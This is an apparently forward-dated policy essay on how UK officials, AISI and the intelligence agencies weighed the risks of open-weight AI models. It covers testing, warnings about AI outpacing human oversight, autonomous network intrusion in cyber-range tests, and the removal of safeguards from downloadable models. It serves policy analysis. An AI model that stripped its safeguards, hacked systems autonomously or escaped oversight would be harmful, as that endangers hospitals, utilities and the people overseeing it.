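Suppose a developer gives AISI a model a month before publishing its weights. AISI fine-tunes it and finds that the altered version can break into a type of network many hospitals use. AISI tells the developer and a minister, and the NCSC checks whether hospitals could fix the weakness in time. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials and agency heads who agree secret assessments for ministers, might compare the finding with reports about which criminal groups are looking for such a tool. A year later, the public might read one sentence about the finding in an AISI report, without the model's name.

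Classified advice carries the most detail because security officials can describe their evidence and how they got it. Ministers can question them and ask for more. But Parliament as a whole doesn't see this advice, nor do most of the officials who write plans for growth. A minister can therefore know about a danger that their department's press release leaves out.

AISI's tests produce evidence that the intelligence agencies can't get by spying on terrorists, since they show what a model could do before anyone has used it for harm. But AISI depends on companies for access to their models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham had to answer questions in the Commons after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. He acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. *The UK's AI Security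 Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as on a delicate path, because it has to keep the trust of companies and ministers while others call for regulation. If AISI published a very blunt report, a company might withhold its next model.

AISI's researchers had a route into Downing Street through Jade Leung, who in May 2026 was both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Starmer. She said she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moved compared with governments, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported.

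Published threat assessments reach far more people, but they can't include secret sources or anything that would help an attacker. Speeches reach even more people but contain less detail. The head of MI5 normally gives one major public speech a year, and the head of MI6 has given two since she took the job in 2025. These speeches can't cover every danger the two agencies are working on.

MPs on select committees can ask officials follow-up questions, which readers of a published assessment cannot do. On 13 October 2026, the day of McCallum's speech, Byrne's committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four large AI companies, and finally AISI and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major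 new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). But civil servants speak for their ministers when they appear before a committee, so they can explain a policy without revealing whether they agree with it. The intelligence agencies mostly answer to the Intelligence and Security Committee instead, which hears evidence in secret and publishes reports with the sensitive parts removed.

### Dropped or secret?

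If GCHQ had written a classified paper in 2025 warning ministers that criminals were adapting Chinese open models, the public would have seen nothing. The same would be true if GCHQ had considered the subject and decided that open models were too weak to matter.

A freedom of information request would not help, because MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, are outside the Freedom of Information Act. Other departments can refuse requests for material that the agencies supplied, and need not confirm that the material exists.

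Officials also have a reason to say less about open models than closed ones, even if they worry about both equally. If AISI finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the company can fix it and AISI can publish the result safely. If AISI finds that a free, downloadable model is good at designing pathogens, nobody can fix the copies people already have, and a public warning might tell a terrorist which model to download. Open release was a concern in 2023 because it can't be reversed, which is also a reason for officials to be discreet about particular models.

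That argument explains why officials wouldn't name a model or describe what it can do, but not why they would stop saying that releases are permanent, which everyone in the field already knows. DSIT published that warning in 2023, and doing so didn't help anyone build a weapon. Officials could have kept repeating the general point if they thought it still mattered to policy.

Silence on a topic is more informative when it comes from a body that would normally have covered it. In January 2024 the NCSC set out to describe how AI would change hacking but made no separate judgement on open models, which suggests that its analysts did not think them very important to the threat at that time. McCallum had to cover terrorism, espionage and hostile states in one speech, so it means almost nothing that he is not known to have discussed how terrorists might obtain a model's weights.

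Funding and staffing can also show whether officials are still concerned, because a government rarely pays people to study a danger it no longer worries about. AISI kept its budget and went on testing open models. MI5's new centre shows that the agency wanted more analysis of AI threats in 2026. But the centre may write mostly for ministers and other agencies, in which case MI5 could become more concerned about AI without the public hearing more about it.

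### One week in late 2026

The warnings returned to public view in late November. The letter from AISI's directors to Burnham is dated Sunday 29 November. He read parts of it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon.

The letter was mainly about AI companies using AI to develop AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI agents now write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still choose the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which may then produce better AI. If this process no longer needed people, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement.

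In the passages Burnham read out, according to Byrne's transcript, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was some evidence this was already speeding up development, but that nobody knew how far it would go. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also told him current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

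These sentences are heavily qualified, and none of them is a forecast that AI will escape control. They were unusual because civil servants had told the prime minister in writing that the country might be heading for serious danger on its present course, and he had chosen to publish what they wrote.

The passages he read out do not mention open models, but the AISI primer suggests a connection. AISI's researchers wrote that automated research might enable AI to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons sooner, leaving less time to test for those abilities and develop protections. If open models continued to trail closed ones by a few months, the first openly released model with those abilities would also arrive sooner.

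Burnham also told the committee that, according to the NCSC, organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to it in November than in the previous six months combined. That is alarming if it reflects a real rise in attacks, but he didn't say how many reports there were, and reports can rise because victims have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report attacks. The comparison doesn't show whether the attackers used open models, closed models or tools bought from other criminals.

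He had a recent example in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, but that investigations were continuing. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about two OpenAI models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing how well models can hack. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The successful attacks took five hours, according to Constantin, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

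The test had no defenders trying to detect and remove the models, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A well-run bank would be a harder target. But no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did. Models went from beating that network to beating a hardened one in about eight months.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards for the test. An ordinary OpenAI customer could therefore not expect the same result, but a user of an equally capable open model could, which makes the test relevant to policy on open models. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds and applies to hacking, somebody may publish an open model with similar abilities between April and August 2027. AISI has not published this forecast, and the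 gap might well be longer for such a difficult task.

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, gave the last warning of the week at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She said that technology was accelerating the pace and scale of every threat, and that "increasingly available and autonomous tools" might bring unprecedented danger in a time of international tension (Metreweli 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). In her first public speech, a year earlier, she had said that control over powerful technologies was passing from states to companies and sometimes to individuals (Metreweli 2025, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*).

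Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, reported that the MI6 chief expected "broad, complex cyber disruption" as attackers and defenders raced to find the same weaknesses. She was less definite about catastrophic risks, saying that AI might give people quicker access to chemical or biological weapons, or help them attack infrastructure and the cryptography on which the economy depends. She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent experts test their models before release, and proposed crisis hotlines with China.

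Metreweli also said that AISI received only 0.004 per cent of what the world spends on AI. The comparison is slightly unfair, because most of that spending pays for chips and data centres, and testing models doesn't require as much money as building them. It would be more useful to compare how fast AISI can test new models with how fast companies produce them.

Her most relevant sentence on open release was "Released models cannot be recalled", which is almost exactly what officials had written before Bletchley and is strictly true only of open models. Her mention of Shanghai is also relevant, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models. But she proposed testing as the remedy, and a company could pass a test and then publish the weights.

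### Did officials disagree with ministers over open release?

No serving official is known to have publicly opposed open release or criticised the programmes that promoted it. The public record does not support the view that intelligence officials and scientists grew more alarmed and quietly rebelled while ministers promoted open models.

Metreweli came closest to disagreeing publicly with the government. In Doha she asked companies to accept testing, and the next day Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release. Her request was consistent with the government's policy since Bletchley, which had been to ask companies rather than compel them. She may privately want a law, but she did not call for one in her speech.

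The other public statements are no better evidence that officials dissented from ministers. Horne's letter appeared alongside one from two ministers with much the same message. AISI's directors sent their warning to Burnham, who quoted it approvingly and thanked Sunak for founding the institute. In Byrne's account of the October hearing, officials admitted that the government was undecided, which doesn't mean they wanted something ministers had refused. The insiders who broke with their employers at that hearing came from AI companies, not from AISI or the agencies.

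Ministers also gave some of the warnings themselves. Kyle had said in Munich that losing control of AI would be catastrophic, and Narayan had told Parliament that malicious actors might strip the safeguards from open models. If officials had been pressing ministers to acknowledge these dangers, they had at least partly succeeded.

If anything, anonymous briefings suggest the opposite. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Those officials shared Reynolds's main worry. But they were talking about regulation in general, and because they were unnamed, it is unclear whether they worked on security or trade, or how many colleagues agreed.

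The agencies' view of ministers' enthusiasm for open models can only be inferred. Worrying about terrorists with biological weapons does not mean an agency disliked that enthusiasm, though some of its officers may have. The agencies also benefit from open models, which they can run on secret networks, and Metreweli described MI6 as an early adopter of AI. A GCHQ analyst could easily be glad to have the current open models while worrying about the next generation.

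The lack of public dissent does not prove that everyone agreed. Civil servants must be politically impartial and carry out ministers' decisions, and they are expected to raise objections privately. Intelligence officers face criminal penalties for disclosing secrets. Any serious argument inside Whitehall about open release would probably become public through a memoir, an inquiry or a resignation, and none of these has revealed such an argument so far.

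### Models for "good actors"

While explaining his fourth principle to the Liaison Committee, Burnham said that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" and keep them from bad ones, according to Byrne's transcript. The Prime Minister's Office shortened this to AI "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Neither version mentions open models, but the fuller wording could change policy on them if Burnham meant it literally.

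A company with a closed model can try to follow this advice, for example by offering a powerful hacking model to banks and security firms before anyone else, but a developer who publishes weights can't choose who downloads them. Read strictly, Burnham's remark rules out the open release of any model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

Burnham probably didn't intend anything so sweeping. Two days later his government announced the Doubleword contract to run open-weight models on British infrastructure, and part of the work was meant to strengthen defence. This is consistent with his remark if he meant only the most capable models, or if he thought existing open models were not dangerous enough to matter. He may also have been thinking about stolen weights or better checks on the customers of closed models. He set no threshold and did not ask any company to stop publishing.

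His first three principles, on control, transparency and independent checks, are also hard to apply after an open release, when the developer cannot stop a copy or learn of every incident. Independent checks would work well if done before the weights are public, and he suggested that the experts might be based inside the companies.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had been more direct in its report twelve days earlier, which listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British policy and warned that Chinese open-weight models were easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of the committee's. This was true of transparency and independent checks, but not of irreversible release.

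The word "concentrate" will also worry anyone who agreed with the 2023 joint statement on openness. Its signatories feared that governments would leave powerful AI with a few companies in the name of safety. Somebody has to decide who the good actors are, and a large American bank is more likely to be chosen than a small charity or a university in Kenya. Burnham did not say who would decide, or what a developer should do with a model it wants everyone to have.

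## What could the UK do about a dangerous open model?

The UK could do little to stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model, but it could do a lot to limit the damage afterwards. In 2023 officials could take some comfort that most open models were not very capable, but that is no longer true.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take the best open model's score on a test and look up when a closed model first reached it. If a closed model reached that score in January and an open one in July, open models are six months behind on that test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year. AISI estimated four to eight months in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated an average of about three months in October 2025.

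The estimates differ partly because the researchers used different tests, and they may all understate how far open models are behind the frontier. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, which doesn't always make it better at real work. Researchers also measure the lag from a closed model's release, but companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves for a while, so the best open model is further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale.

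Even a one-year gap between open and closed models protects people much less than it used to. A model a year behind the frontier in 2023 could write a clumsy phishing email, but one a year behind the closed models of late 2026 could break into a hardened company network without human help. The 2023 warning about irreversible release now applies to far more capable models.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

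Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

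Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up part of its model's ability for the sake of safety. No British law required this, and few people would have noticed if the company hadn't done it. But the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Hacking consists largely of understanding software and patiently trying things, so a model that becomes a much better programmer will also become a better hacker, even if it has read less about attacks.

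Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back, but an attacker has to teach a model anything it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them from AISI, tested this on small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. The models then withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because making a pathogen depends more on specialised facts that a developer can find and remove.

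Moonshot also waited twelve days before it published K3.1 Pro's weights, on 4 November. DSIT had suggested in 2023 that companies start with a reversible release like this, though twelve days is not long to find out what a model can do. On 3 December K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a broad index of AI abilities, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### Does one more open model make a difference?

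Defenders of open release argue that governments should judge a model by what it adds to the tools people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out this test and called it marginal risk. If a fraudster can already write convincing letters with ten other free models, an eleventh adds little risk. The same is true of a model that repeats information available in any university library.

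It makes sense to judge an open model's danger by how much it adds to what people can already find, and some frightening examples don't show that it adds anything. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered. This shows that it no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer would have worked or was better than what Yoon could have found in scientific papers. Scientists first built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002.

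But the baseline rises with each release. If six companies in turn each publish a model slightly better at hacking than the last, each can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though the six together have given criminals a large new ability. In any case, K3.1 Pro was not a small step, at least compared with its predecessor.

Fixed thresholds would deal with the moving baseline. In 2024 NTIA, the US government's agency for telecoms and information policy, recommended that the government watch for signs of risk, including a narrowing gap between open and closed models, and if any of them crossed a threshold set in advance, change its policy on open models. NTIA did not think the evidence at the time justified restrictions. Britain has asked companies to set thresholds since 2023 but has never published its own for open release.

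### Before the release

Suppose a Chinese company launches a model on its website and says it will publish the weights in two weeks. AISI pays for an account, tests the model and finds it alarmingly good at breaking into the systems that control water treatment. AISI can't remove the safeguards through an ordinary account, but it suspects someone with the weights could make the model much more dangerous.

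AISI can start by asking the company for the weights, or for a version without safeguards. The company may agree, since it might not know about the problem and probably wouldn't want to be blamed for poisoned water. Testers need to strip out an open model's safeguards because criminals can do the same. Tech Policy Press rightly rejects the argument that this makes testing pointless. However, the company can ignore whatever AISI finds.

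British diplomats would then have to ask the Chinese government to intervene, since only it could reliably order the company to stop. It has laws that let it do so. In 2020, for example, it added some AI technologies to the list of exports that need its permission. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and it would not want criminals using the model to attack its own water supply either. But it also benefits from the popularity of Chinese open models, and British officials would have to explain the danger without showing a rival state how to attack British water companies. Two weeks would be very little time for these talks unless the two governments had already agreed whom to call.

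Export controls would not help with a model released from China, because Britain can only require a licence for sensitive technology leaving the UK. They might not stop a British developer either. Export controls generally exempt technology "in the public domain", meaning technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, which fairly describes an open-weight model. The exemption sensibly allows people to send published scientific papers abroad without a licence. It is less clear whether a developer would need a licence to make controlled technology public for the first time. Ministers could settle this by putting powerful weights on the control list and stating that uploading them counts as an export.

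The United States tried something close to this in January 2025, when the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open models, meaning those whose developers had published the weights. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when people could already download a better model. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later.

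### On the day

The company now uploads the weights, probably to its own site and to Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open models. British ministers can ask Hugging Face to take the weights down. It might well agree if AISI's evidence were good, and removing them would slow the spread among casual users. By then, though, thousands of people would have copies, and some would share them on other sites or directly with one another.

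If Hugging Face refused, ministers might try to use the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites where users share content to remove illegal material once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to make internet providers block a site. A site that lets people upload models may well fall under the Act. But a site has to treat a file as illegal only if publishing or possessing it is a crime, and publishing a model that is good at hacking is not generally a crime. Parliament can make particular kinds of model illegal, as ministers proposed in 2025 for image models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Writing such an offence for a general-purpose model would be much harder, because the model also has lawful uses.

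The Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to covering the release of a dangerous open model. Section 3A, which Parliament added in 2006 to deal with hacking tools, makes it an offence to supply a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. Weights are data, so a prosecutor could try to bring a case. The developer would reply that it published a general-purpose tool and did not believe it was likely to be used for hacking. A warning from AISI might matter legally, because a company that had read the test results would find this harder to claim. The argument for prosecution is untested, and it could equally deter a British university from publishing a useful model for security research. The threat of prosecution would have almost no effect on executives in China who had no plans to visit the UK.

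The Act works much better against people who use the model. Anyone in Britain who breaks into a water company's computers commits a crime, whether they used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all. The police need to find them first, and if they used an open model, no developer has a log of what they asked it to do.

### Limits on use in Britain

Ministers have more power over what British organisations run on their own computers. In August 2026 the government proposed to extend that power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister would be able to order companies in these sectors, and in data centres and digital infrastructure, to stop buying from a particular supplier, restrict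 their use of its products or remove equipment they had already installed. The government adapted the idea from the law it used to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from 5G networks.

Ministers would be able to give companies directions in "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", according to the government's wording in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Martin found that ministers would have to name the company that received a direction but not the supplier it was about, and could forbid the company to discuss it.

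A minister could probably use this power to make a power station stop running a Chinese open model. That would help if the model had a hidden flaw or a deliberate back door, the sort of danger the Huawei ban addressed. It wouldn't protect the power station from a hacker in another country who used the same model. The secrecy also suits open models poorly, because if the minister orders one energy company to remove a model and can't say publicly which one, a dentist or small software firm that downloaded the same file won't be warned about it.

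The MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause that would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an AI emergency. The text is in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI. The power would be useful against the largest open models, because they need far more computing power than a laptop has and many people rent time in a data centre to run them. A minister could cut off a gang that was running its model on rented machines in Slough, but would need another government's help if the machines were in Malaysia. The power would also become less useful as people made smaller versions of the model that needed less equipment.

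### The clause of October 2026

The government tabled a further amendment to the bill on 19 October, this time about AI itself. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would consult industry and write the detailed rules later, in secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament usually approves or rejects without changing. Smith thinks the clause is much more powerful and would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run tests and impose sanctions on those that refused.

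Both descriptions could be accurate. A government that wants to investigate an incident needs some power to demand information and examine the model involved, and if the clause is broad, a later minister could also use that power before an incident. The clause would then do part of what the lapsed frontier AI bill was meant to do. Smith complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and that Monday 26 October would probably be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. That complaint is fair even if one supports the power. The clause would require nothing of developers until ministers had made the secondary legislation.

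Smith also believes the clause could cover developers of open-weight models. She argues that if an energy company used a product built on such a model, both the model and its developer might count as a "critical supplier" under the bill. The bill lets regulators set security duties for important suppliers to essential services.

An earlier amendment gives some reason to doubt this. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones's amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*, would have covered anyone who supplied an essential service "directly or through one or more intermediaries". They said they wanted regulators to be able to look beyond "immediate contractual suppliers", which suggests that the bill's existing definition covered only those suppliers.

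Whether the bill covers the developer of an open model may depend on who runs the model. A hospital that pays Moonshot to use Kimi over the internet has a contract with Moonshot, so Moonshot could be a critical supplier. If the hospital pays a British firm to run Kimi on British machines, much as Doubleword will run open models for the government, its contract is with that firm. If the hospital's own engineers download the weights, there is no supply contract. Unless the October clause or later regulations widen the definition, the bill may miss the developer in the last two cases, which are the usual ways to use an open model. Even a wide definition would apply only where an essential service used the model, so it would not cover a developer whose model was used only by criminals.

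### Stronger defences

Better defences would help no matter who built the model, where they published it or how the attacker got hold of it. This was the main theme of the measures Narayan announced on 12 October 2026, a week before the government tabled its clause.

| Measure | What the government announced | Use against a dangerous open model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI hardening | An urgent extension of work to find and fix weaknesses in government systems | Gives attackers fewer ways in, whatever model they use |
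| Response to AI agents | Plans for what government should do when agents cause serious harm | Could limit the damage, but nobody can switch off every copy |
| Changes to the cyber bill | Ministers to consider reporting of near misses and better study of AI incidents | Warns other organisations about a new kind of attack |
| Verification | Work on how British hardware expertise could help check developers' claims | Useful before release if the developer cooperates |

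The hardening programme was the most advanced of these and had produced measurable results. Narayan told Parliament that two pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) across 18 departments. He did not say how many were serious, and government still has a great deal of old software to check.

Such work is more valuable because open models lag behind closed ones. During that lag, British organisations can use the best closed models to find their own weaknesses before anyone can download an open model that is equally good at finding them. A water company, for example, could repair its control systems in the spring, before such a model is released in the autumn. This requires access to the closed model, staff who can make the repairs and money to replace equipment that can't be repaired, and hospitals are well known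 to be short of all three.

Defences against biological weapons have to work in the physical world. Someone who gets instructions from a model still needs materials and equipment, and may have to order DNA from a company that makes it. In October 2024, DSIT published guidance asking these companies to check orders and customers for signs of danger. The checks are voluntary, but they apply whichever kind of AI model the customer used.

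In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is stronger than anything DSIT wrote in 2023. Like Burnham's later remark about "good actors", it would rule out publishing any dangerous model's weights if taken literally, but Narayan's statement to Parliament the same day does not mention open models. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not specify where legislation was needed.

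Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. They were a sensible start as a programme for surviving attacks, but they would do nothing to make the attacks less likely.

### What the Commons committee wanted

Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tried to deal with both in *Guardrails for growth*. It thought open-weight models created "new concerns of different uncontrolled harms", and was particularly concerned about Chinese models. Their low price and easy access would probably speed up their adoption worldwide, so AI from outside the UK's jurisdiction might become embedded throughout the British economy.

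The committee's argument is about dependence as well as misuse. A thousand British firms might build their products on the same Chinese model because it is free and good. If someone then found a serious flaw in the model, no supplier would have a list of the firms using it.

The committee identified ten gaps in British policy and made recommendations on each. The eighth is "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release", but three of the others would matter just as much in the case of the Chinese model and the water companies:

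- The government has no legal power to obtain a model for testing.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
- No one in government can restrict or halt a deployment.

MPs were right to list irreversible release separately, because a power to halt deployment is no use once an open model has been uploaded. Any safeguard therefore has to apply before then and require more of the developer.

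Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, and they propose several tiers of openness in place of a choice between open and closed. The developer would move a model to a more open tier only after a rigorous assessment of the risks. This might resemble DSIT's 2023 advice to release a model in stages and let outsiders try to make it dangerous, except that the company could publish the weights only if the outsiders failed. The hard part would be deciding what counts as failure, since a determined attacker may have more time than the outsiders had.

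The committee thought no single law would be enough, so it wanted targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. Most of these would apply to British developers or criminals, but only the convention could do much about a company in China. The committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

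The government's reply to the committee is due by mid-January 2027. In December, Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release, so ministers are unlikely to accept all of the committee's recommendations. Burnham's principles touch on several of the other gaps the committee identified, but they don't address this one.

### Would limits only hurt British users?

The best argument against national limits on open models is that they would mainly restrict legitimate users. If Britain banned a dangerous Chinese model, criminals would keep using it after hospitals, banks and universities had deleted it. The ban would not remove copies on servers in other countries, and British security researchers would have to defend the country against a tool they were not allowed to study.

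Restricting the publication of weights would also have drawbacks for the UK. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warned that it could slow research on AI safety and push talent and investment into more permissive countries. That warning was addressed to the United States, which has most of the world's leading AI companies. Britain has far fewer, and a start-up in Cambridge could easily move to Paris or San Francisco.

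Smith points to research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction, and if she is right, new rules might bring Britain closer to the European figure. But the difference is only four percentage points, although the EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain has none. Some politicians would accept that increase in exchange for better information about dangerous models. Delays are also mainly a problem with closed models, because a company can easily exclude Britain from a service, but not from a file it posts for the whole world.

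The objection is correct about misuse by people overseas, since no British law would have kept the weights of K3.1 Pro off the internet. It is much weaker for the other dangers. An order to remove a flawed model from power stations would protect them from the flaw even if it had no effect on criminals. The objection also doesn't apply to defences, which burden only the people who have to pay for them.

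It doesn't apply to developers in Britain either. Few of them are at the frontier now, but the government is trying to create more through its Sovereign AI Unit and the expansion of public computing. It could attach conditions to that help without a new law. For example, it could require a company that trained a powerful model on the public supercomputer in Bristol to let AISI test the weights, with the safeguards removed, before publishing them.
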